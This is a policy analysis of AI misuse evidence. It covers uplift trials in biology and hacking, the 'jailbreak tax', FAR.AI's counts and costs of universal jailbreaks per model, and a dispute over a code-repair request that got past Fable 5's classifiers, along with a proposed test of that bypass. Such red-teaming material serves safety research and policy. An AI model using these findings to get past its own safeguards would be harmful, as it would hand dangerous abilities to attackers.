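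*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the expected harm from nine kinds of cyberattack against a no-AI baseline. The estimates came from cybersecurity experts and from AI models playing experts. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the expected harm, though Murray and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers. The result is about AI in general, so it couldn't show that one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

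Murray and colleagues also distinguish three ways that AI can help attackers. It can make each attack more likely to succeed, let an attacker launch more attacks, or make it feasible to attack better-defended victims. Most trials measure only the first. A model that let a criminal attack a thousand small businesses instead of ten might show no uplift in a trial that records whether each participant succeeded once.

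Web search is the usual baseline in trials, but it is becoming artificial because search engines now put AI-written answers above the results, and the people running trials have to block them. The measured uplift also depends on what the searchers find. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI did better than those using web search without AI on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. On the eighth, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and the group without AI scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. The researchers suspect that handing over the paper removed AI's advantage, although that task had other problems, including models that refused to help.

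### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models gave notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. But they point out that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

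A trial with ten participants can detect only a very large effect. Suppose five people work with the model and five without it, and nobody without it succeeds. At least four of the five with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. If three did, the result would be inconclusive, even though a real increase from none in five to three in five would be alarming.

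Zhang and colleagues' own study was larger. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and web search. Another 47 people who could program did longer tasks with one or the other. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

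The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what someone better at using AI would get from the same model.

All of this work was done on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. For eight weeks the novices worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA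 and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group managed to grow cells, 69% against 55%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

This result is only partly reassuring. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from AI multiplying the success rate by about 0.25 to multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, and probably not above 2.6 times.

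The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into capable virologists. It can't rule out a moderate increase in novices' success rate, or a large one for the few with unusual talent. No trial of a practical size could detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which might matter a great deal if success meant an epidemic. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result doesn't show that a model released in 2026 is safe.

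### Expert answers without much uplift

Amazon, whose report led to the Fable dispute, has run one of the largest uplift trials on a model of its own. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant coursework, to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used web search, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and some started with web search and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used.

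Amazon set the threshold in advance. Some part of the plans had to show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer met the threshold when retested.

The experts also judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, but the trial did not confirm material uplift in either field. A transcript full of expert advice is therefore weak evidence of uplift by itself. The information may be available elsewhere, or a novice may be unable to use it.

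Setting the threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it after seeing the results. But Amazon set a fairly demanding threshold, so a real improvement of 8% of the scale would have counted as no material uplift. The scores were also only experts' guesses about whether the plans would work, since nobody could ethically try them.

### Hacking trials that dated within months

The largest randomised cyber trial gave a similar result, but it went out of date almost immediately. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading chatbots while they attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points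 for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Most effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

RAND published this in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from giving the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks by themselves. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that needed no knowledge of hacking. The earlier participants had eight hours. The follow-up didn't test a new group of novices, but someone who only has to start the program and restart it when it gets stuck needs little expertise.

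These studies suggest that novices gain most, which makes sense because they have the most to learn, but other evidence points the other way. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a hacking contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without, experienced teams made sizeable gains and weaker ones did less well. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that teams had registered either as AI teams or as human teams, so the stronger AI teams may simply have been better at setting up their agents. Murray and colleagues found that neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. A red-team report should therefore specify what kind of person the model would be helping, since a novice may need help that an expert finds trivial and may have no use for help that would save an expert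 months.

Task difficulty also affects whether a comparison can detect uplift. If almost everyone fails, as in RAND's harder challenges, or if everyone succeeds, the groups look equal however useful the AI is. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, partly because both scored close to the maximum on many tests. Harder tests showed a large gap between them. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models may have had the same problem.

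### Whether a jailbreak makes the model worse

A jailbroken model might give less uplift than its ordinary answers suggest, because complicated jailbreaks can make it less capable. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91% on Meta's Llama models, and the larger ones did no better. A few jailbreak methods caused almost no loss.

Newer models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum thinking time. The strongest attack cut Opus's score by about 2%. The paper advises developers not to count on jailbreaks ruining a model's answers, and this advice is more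 convincing because it comes from Anthropic, which would benefit if they did. The Llama models were older and weaker, which may be why size made no difference among them.

Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Building a cyberattack is usually a long task, so a loss that large would matter. But Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more. Amazon's technique was a short, ordinary request to repair some code, so it probably reduced Fable's ability very little.

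### The argument from a failed safeguard

Anthropic's answer to the government was essentially that Amazon had shown no uplift. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, thought the bypass was serious anyway. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. The model underneath Fable has abilities that are too dangerous for the public.
2. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using them.
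3. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard.
4. A method that got past it for a harmless request will also get past it for dangerous ones.
5. The public may therefore be able to use the dangerous abilities, even though the demonstration was harmless.

Sacks didn't state the fourth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

There is good evidence for the first step, at least for part of what Mythos can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Its lead in finding flaws is less clear. Companies reported many more flaws once they had Mythos, but they had also started spending much more to find them. In curl, which is very heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

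Anthropic accepts the second step, since it describes Fable as the same model with stronger safeguards. It also accepts the third, though Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, does not.

The fourth step is the weak one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives a sympathetic version of the government's case in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only a couple of flowers, the worrying part is that it got out. Mowshowitz would accept that reasoning in many other cases where something went wrong without causing harm, but doesn't think anything went wrong here. The comparison is also flawed because classifiers check each request and answer separately, so getting one request through doesn't switch them off for the next, the way opening a cage leaves it open.

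That doesn't fully answer the government, though. A request to repair code looks much the same whether the flaw is famous or unknown, so a classifier that let Amazon's requests through might also let through a request about more dangerous code. The better objection is that a repair mainly shows the attacker where the flaw is. Mythos has a clear lead in writing exploits, but its lead in finding flaws is doubtful. Mowshowitz argues that someone who has to work backwards from the repair and then build the attack gains little by using Mythos instead of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

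But an attacker could use two models. Anthropic has found that its public models can also build exploits when their safeguards are off, although fewer than Mythos Preview can. If Fable's repair revealed a flaw that no other public model could find, a weaker model might be able to build the exploit.

To check the fourth step for a narrow jailbreak, somebody has to try the method on a dangerous task.

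### Mowshowitz's test

Mowshowitz proposed a test for counterfactual uplift. It would use valuable, real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable and Amazon's technique, while others would try with the two weaker models. If only the person with Fable succeeds, the technique gives uplift.

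Real software is a better test target than a standard benchmark. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

For a fair test, the weaker models should get as many attempts and as much computing power as Fable, since they may otherwise fail only because they weren't run for long enough. The testers should also run Mythos without safeguards under the same conditions. If Mythos can't find the flaw without a hint, Fable's failure to find it would be uninformative. The testers should let the weaker models try to finish anything Fable starts, and use several flaws that are hard both to find and to exploit.

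| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fable finds and exploits the flaw, and the weaker models fail | The technique gives the public a Mythos-level ability, and Anthropic was wrong to call the finding minor |
| Fable reveals the flaw but writes no exploit | The danger depends on whether a weaker model or a skilled person can finish the attack |
| The safeguards block the request or the answer | The safeguards that let the harmless request through still work on this dangerous one |
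| Fable complies but misses the flaw | The request gets through, but it doesn't bring out the feared ability on this target |
| The weaker models succeed too | The target was too easy to test for a Mythos-level ability |

A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If Fable failed on 20 different flaws, Amazon's method could still work on up to about 14% of similar ones. Twenty failures would be enough to reject the claim that the method generally unlocks Mythos, but not to show that it never does.

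Nobody should publish the details, because a working attack on unpatched software would endanger everyone who uses it. As with any confidential reproduction, the testers could publish just the totals, and here they should also leave out the software's name. They shouldn't delay a repair for the experiment either, since they can tell the developers about the flaw immediately and run the test on a private copy of the old version.

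## Whether availability from other models is a defence

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June 2026 was that other public models would have given an attacker the same help. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic called the capability in Amazon's report "widely available from other models". Turning that into a reason to keep a model online takes a few more steps:

1. Other models give attackers the same help.
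2. If this model went offline, attackers would switch to them.
3. Taking this model offline would therefore prevent no harm.
4. It would still cost honest users something, so the model should stay online.

Suspending only one model achieves nothing if the other models are equal and every attacker would switch to them, but usually both claims are only partly true.

### What counts as the same help

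A fair comparison gives every model the same task, the same budget and the same number of attempts, and gives none of them hints.

Models have to be compared on the task in the finding, because models with similar overall scores may succeed at different things. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a hacking benchmark updated in November 2026, has each model attack 100 simulated web systems. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21. The totals don't show whether they solved the same ones, so either model might be useless to an attacker looking for one particular kind of flaw. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 solved none, although the older Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. A small model can match a large one on an easy task and fail completely on harder ones.

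Even BB Arena didn't test models on equal budgets, since it ran some at "High" effort and others at "Max". The number of attempts also matters, because a rival that succeeds once in a hundred tries is less useful than a model that succeeds on the first try.

The rule that other models get no hints is the easiest condition to break by accident. Someone who has read Fable's answer knows which part of the program contains the flaw, and pointing a weaker model to that part may remove most of the difficulty. Anthropic hasn't published its prompts, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The developer also wants rival models to find the flaw, which is a good reason for someone else to run the comparison.

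Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable launched, it passed risky requests to Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. Yet in Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8 matched what Fable had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8 can apparently replace Fable only for easy tasks, so the defence that other models offer the same capability applies only to those tasks.

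### What it costs to break each model

A rival model must also answer the harmful request, either directly or after an easy jailbreak. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests measured how easily an attacker could jailbreak four leading models. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 mostly public techniques. They combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one of these five fields.

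| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. Fable and Sol began the tests at a lower reasoning setting than the other two models, which should have made them easier to jailbreak, but they still resisted the attacks.

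Attackers may be able to get help from other models with cyberattacks but not with biological weapons. For cyberattacks alone, the cost of breaking Grok fell to $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that anyone could find the ingredients of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, although FAR.AI's grader may have missed some.

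These results don't show that Grok's help is as good as Fable's would be. Timm and colleagues graded compliance, not accuracy, and they tested conversations only, not long agent tasks. They also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two of the rivals Anthropic named, and found no universal jailbreak for either. (AISI had broken GPT-5.5 in April, but FAR.AI used only fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the model's replies.)

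Anthropic had not compared Fable with the models that were easiest to break. This makes no difference for Amazon's requests, because Anthropic says the models it did compare found the flaws without any bypass. For a more dangerous task, an attacker would need a single model that is both capable enough and easy enough to break, so it isn't enough to show that one rival is capable and another is breakable.

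The differences between models remained large in November. In Gray Swan's public contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant.

### Whether attackers would switch

Suppose that a share *s* of attackers would switch to a rival, and that they would succeed there *r* times as often as they do now. If harm is proportional to the number of successes, then:

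share of harm prevented = 1 − *s* × *r*

If 90% of the people misusing a model would switch to another one and succeed 80% as often, taking the model offline prevents 28% of the harm. If both figures are 95%, it still prevents about 10%, which could be worth doing when the harm is very large. It prevents nothing only if everyone switches and succeeds as often as before.

FAR.AI expects most refused attackers to try several models, until they give up, get caught or find one they can break. This seems likely, especially when breaking the next model costs $58, but FAR.AI offers no data on what attackers do. Its own researchers did switch to downloadable models when commercial ones kept refusing to rate how harmful their test requests were.

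Researchers with a project to finish are probably more like determined attackers than casual ones. A teenager who wants to try a cyberattack may lose interest after a few refusals, while a criminal gang will probably keep going. But the gang may find that the rival model is more expensive or slower, or that its developer monitors users more closely and shuts down their accounts.

Monitoring can also be a reason against a suspension. If a suspension pushes attackers from Fable, which Anthropic monitors for misuse, to a model that nobody monitors, they may become harder to catch, and the suspension could do more harm than good.

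A rival model hosted on a company's servers may not stay available either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do, and that the public got access on July 9. Anyone who defends a model by pointing to a hosted rival is therefore assuming that the government will not restrict the rival.

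### Models that nobody can withdraw

Downloadable models are the most reliable baseline for comparison because nobody can recall the copies. If an attacker can get the same help from one of them as from a hosted model, suspending the hosted model won't make that help unavailable.

Open-weight models also have weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes. Davies said in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

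Kimi K2.7 may therefore be the most useful example on Anthropic's list of rival models, because its maker, Moonshot, usually releases its models' weights. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were Anthropic's own. Their success is good evidence that the exploit was easy to write, but it does little to show that the harm was unavoidable, because Anthropic could have taken those models offline too.

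Downloadable models are an imperfect substitute for hosted ones, because the largest need expensive hardware and the best have usually been somewhat less capable than the best hosted models. That gap may be closing. CBS News reports that researchers think China's open-weight models are helping it catch up with the United States. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of hosted models will give attackers only what they could already get from a downloaded one.

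### When every developer points to the others

Suppose three companies have equally capable models and the same jailbreak works on all of them. Attackers use it for 100 attacks a year, switching freely between the models. If one or two of the companies took their models offline, there would still be 100 attacks a year. The attacks would stop only if all three models were offline.

At the start, each company can truthfully say that suspending its model alone would prevent none of the 100 attacks. If a government accepts this defence from all three, it never suspends any of the models, and the attacks continue even though suspending all three would stop them. Each company can use the defence as long as another model is online, so the company with the last model online would lose it even though its model is no more dangerous than before.

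If the same output is available from other models, suspending one model is pointless if nothing else will change. The jailbreak may still be harmful and worth fixing. When the rivals are hosted models, a government that accepts this argument should consider what it can do about them too.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards asks whether a model resists common attacks that other developers already know how to stop with publicly described defences that are already in use. Under this standard, a developer can't excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to a competitor with a weaker one. FAR.AI suggests using the standard for government purchasing and for deciding which models need more testing, but doesn't propose taking models offline for failing it.

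### The rising baseline

The problem gets worse over time if each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every release helps attackers 10% more than the one before. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor will see only a 10% increase each time and approve them all. After ten releases, attackers get about 2.6 times as much help as they did at the start.

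Some of Anthropic's language allows for this defence. Its June 12 statement says that Fable's safeguards make the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". The severity scale it outlined later that month uses existing tools as its baseline. Some developers' safety policies also make allowance for what rivals have released. But being comparable to existing models isn't very reassuring if those models are already too dangerous.

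A regulator could detect the gradual increase by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had at the start of 2025, as well as with its current rivals. This would help the regulator decide what developers should be allowed to release and how strong their safeguards must be.

For the narrower decision about suspending one model, the regulator should still use the current baseline, which is what attackers can do with the other models available now, because taking Fable offline in 2026 couldn't return them to the tools they had in 2025. Downloadable models can't be recalled, so they belong in the comparison whether or not anyone should have released them. The regulator should count hosted rivals, which could also be suspended, only for as long as it expects them to stay online with the same weakness.

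### Singling out one developer

Anthropic's complaint in June was partly about fairness. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that GPT-5.5 and the other models Anthropic considered equivalent faced no similar export controls. If those models were equivalent, the order took a product away from Anthropic's customers without protecting anyone, since an attacker could open an account with OpenAI instead.

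Singling out one company may also weaken safety in the longer term. A developer that invites outsiders to test its model will receive more findings than one that doesn't. If findings lead to suspensions only for the model tested, developers have a reason to avoid testers. Customers of a suspended model may also move to one with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's July results suggest that Fable's users could have done so, although by then Fable had an extra classifier it lacked in June.

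The administration replied that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos, disputing that other models gave the same help. If true, that would justify treating Anthropic differently. A government might also have to act on one model before it has had time to test the others. That justifies different treatment only briefly, because trying a written jailbreak on several hosted models may take only hours.

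The alternative is to act on all equivalent models together, which is the only approach that stops any attacks in the example of the three companies. Anthropic comes close to proposing this when it asks for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", although it isn't asking for more suspensions.

Joint suspension has serious problems, though. It takes away the models that honest users would otherwise have switched to, so the total harm may be far more than three times the harm of suspending one. It also fails if even one good substitute remains, such as a downloadable model or one run by a company in a country that won't cooperate. And the government would have to show that the jailbreak works on every model it suspends.

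A joint deadline for a fix seems better than suspension in most cases. The government would test the technique on every comparable hosted model, tell all the affected developers privately, and give them the same time to block it. Users would keep their models, and no developer could excuse its delay by pointing to the others. If one developer missed the deadline after the rest had fixed the problem, attackers would have fewer other models to use, so suspending that developer's model would do more good.

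### Two kinds of substitute

The claim that "other models can do the same" may be about attackers or about ordinary users. If attackers have an equally good substitute, suspending the model prevents less harm, which favours leaving it online. But a substitute for ordinary users favours taking the model offline, because they lose less from the suspension.

| | Ordinary users have a good substitute | Ordinary users have no good substitute |
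|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have a good substitute** | Little benefit and little cost | Little benefit and a high cost, so the case for staying online is strongest |
| **Attackers have no good substitute** | A large benefit and little cost, so the case for a suspension is strongest | A large benefit and a high cost |

Suppose a jailbreak gets an ordinary chatbot to write scam emails, and nine other chatbots write equally convincing scams and are just as good at honest work. If 99% of the scammers switch and do equally well, a suspension prevents only 1% of the scams. But honest users can switch too, and lose little more than the time it takes to open another account. The developer is right that a suspension would achieve almost nothing, but it can't also claim that its customers would be badly hurt. Because a short suspension would do them so little harm, even modest doubt that the other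 chatbots' scams are as convincing could justify one.

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in one of the four models FAR.AI tested, while the other three still refuse such requests. Ordinary users can move to those three for almost everything they do, but attackers can't easily do the same. Attackers could try a downloadable model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which will almost certainly comply but may not know enough to replace the suspended model. If it doesn't, only ordinary users have a good substitute, and the case for a suspension is strong. Drug regulators also give weight to whether patients have a good substitute. The diabetes drug troglitazone, for example, left the US market once safer alternatives were available.

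Benchmarks can separately measure whether other models answer harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse the first kind while still answering the second. The separate results are more useful than the combined score for deciding on a suspension, because a rival that answers everything could replace the suspended model for both malicious and honest users, while one that refuses only harmful requests could replace it only for honest users. Officials would also need to know how good the rival's answers are.

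Fable's ordinary users had only a partial substitute. Anthropic said at launch that Fable led on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tested, and that its lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Fortune (2026) that Fable performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other leading models. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, and customers had access to Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it.

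Anthropic told customers that Fable was far ahead of its rivals and told the government that attackers would lose nothing without it. These claims are consistent as long as the safeguards work, because customers then get Fable's full ability for legitimate tasks while attackers get only what they could find elsewhere. If Amazon's technique could get past the safeguards on more dangerous tasks, attackers would gain abilities they couldn't get from other models.

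## What developers' own safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. All three are fairly detailed about what the company must do before releasing a dangerous model. None specifies when failing safeguards would oblige the company to take down a model already in use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, a week after Fable 5 came back online. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI still used its thresholds to assess GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 but was already rewriting the framework,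 according to that month's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies can change these policies whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and protection against theft of the model |
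| Anthropic | It can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least the same protections, over a wider range of uses |
| Anthropic | It has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Public reports on the model's behaviour, Anthropic's monitoring and the level of risk |
| Anthropic | It can replace the company's researchers, or AI is doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, and tests of the model's behaviour |
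| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Security controls and, for the first two, safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in any of the three | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before release |
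| Google | Two lower "tracked" levels, for weapons and for models that might evade oversight | Proportionately lighter measures |

OpenAI bases its thresholds on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A jailbreak that produces one exploit for a known flaw is, by itself, far below this threshold.

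Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks. The edition in force in June apparently had none either, since Anthropic's list of its July changes doesn't mention removing one. The Fable dispute was therefore about an ability for which the framework set no threshold. Anthropic had built strong cyber safeguards for Fable anyway, but its framework had no standard for judging whether Amazon's finding showed that those safeguards had failed.

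All three companies measure at least some abilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. The baseline for Google's misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI, and the wording of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a baseline of the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines show gradual increases in risk that comparisons with the latest models miss.

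The companies also try to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. An outsider who jailbreaks the public version will therefore rarely teach the company much about what the model can do. The jailbreak is more useful as evidence about whether the safeguards work.

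### When a released model's safeguards fail

OpenAI comes closest to having a rule for when evidence should force a model offline. If it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is a low bar, and most credible red-team reports would probably meet it. But OpenAI doesn't specify what the review must find before it takes a model offline. Its reviewers are supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours a patch over a suspension.

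After an incident, Google may update its safeguards, its risk assessment and the model's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Important changes to a safety case go back to an internal reviewer. Google releases a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, so a reviewer who decides that the risk has become unacceptable ought to stop the deployment, though Google doesn't state this step.

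Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

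Anthropic now promises to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, generally in its next risk report, and it publishes these reports every three to six months. It would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This doesn't oblige the company to pause, so a tester with a serious finding can't use it to require one.

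The most useful wording is in Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations on chemical and biological weapons, under which developers should make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that works on most attempts and survives several patches would defeat that case, but one that works once in fifty attempts, or that the developer blocks the next day, probably would not. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

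The success rates that Gray Swan measured in November for biological requests to OpenAI's and Google's models fall in the wide gap between those two examples. Neither company's framework contains a figure that would show whether those rates count as a failure.

OpenAI may have such figures internally. Under its framework, the company chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The framework suggests measures such as how much effort red-teamers need, how common jailbreaks are and how quickly OpenAI patches them, but it gives no pass marks. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so they don't amount to much of a commitment. If OpenAI published its pass marks, a tester could show that a safeguard had fallen below the company's own standard, which would leave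 less to argue about.

A Chinese framework does link a level of risk to suspension. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models as normal, but must add safeguards to yellow-zone models and control their release. They must suspend development, deployment or both for models in the red zone, which covers risks the laboratory considers intolerable.

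This is clearer than anything in the three American frameworks, but it would settle only part of a dispute like the one over Fable. The tester would still have to show that the jailbreak put the model in the red zone, and the developer could answer that the jailbreak had reached only harmless material. The laboratory placed every recent model it tested in the green or yellow zone, so its own results gave no grounds for a suspension.

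### Whose evidence counts, and who decides

None of the three companies rules out evidence from outsiders. OpenAI lists public jailbreak contests and reports of jailbreaks among the ways to check a safeguard. Google uses external evaluations, and Anthropic includes outside tests in its risk reports, where each company considers them appropriate. But none of the three promises to answer an unsolicited finding within a fixed time or to explain why it rejected one.

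Anthropic gives outsiders the most formal role. It must get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can criticise Anthropic's reasoning but can't block a release.

An organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic can't be a reviewer, which would exclude Amazon. The rule makes sense for a review that depends on the reviewer's judgment. But a financial interest would be a poor reason to disregard a jailbreak report, because a neutral team can rerun the jailbreak no matter who found it.

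Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded outside evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They should be able to check a disputed finding against internal evidence that Amazon or an independent researcher would not see.

Anthropic may come to depend less on outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the classifiers for biological weapons. Even if the result is right, outsiders will still be useful for confirming what the company reports about its own product.

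OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't delay the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide together. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls Google's new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

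When a tester and a developer disagree about a finding, these frameworks leave the decision to the developer.

### Allowances for rivals

All three frameworks allow a company to take rivals' models into account, but the conditions vary a lot. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use a rival's model instead.

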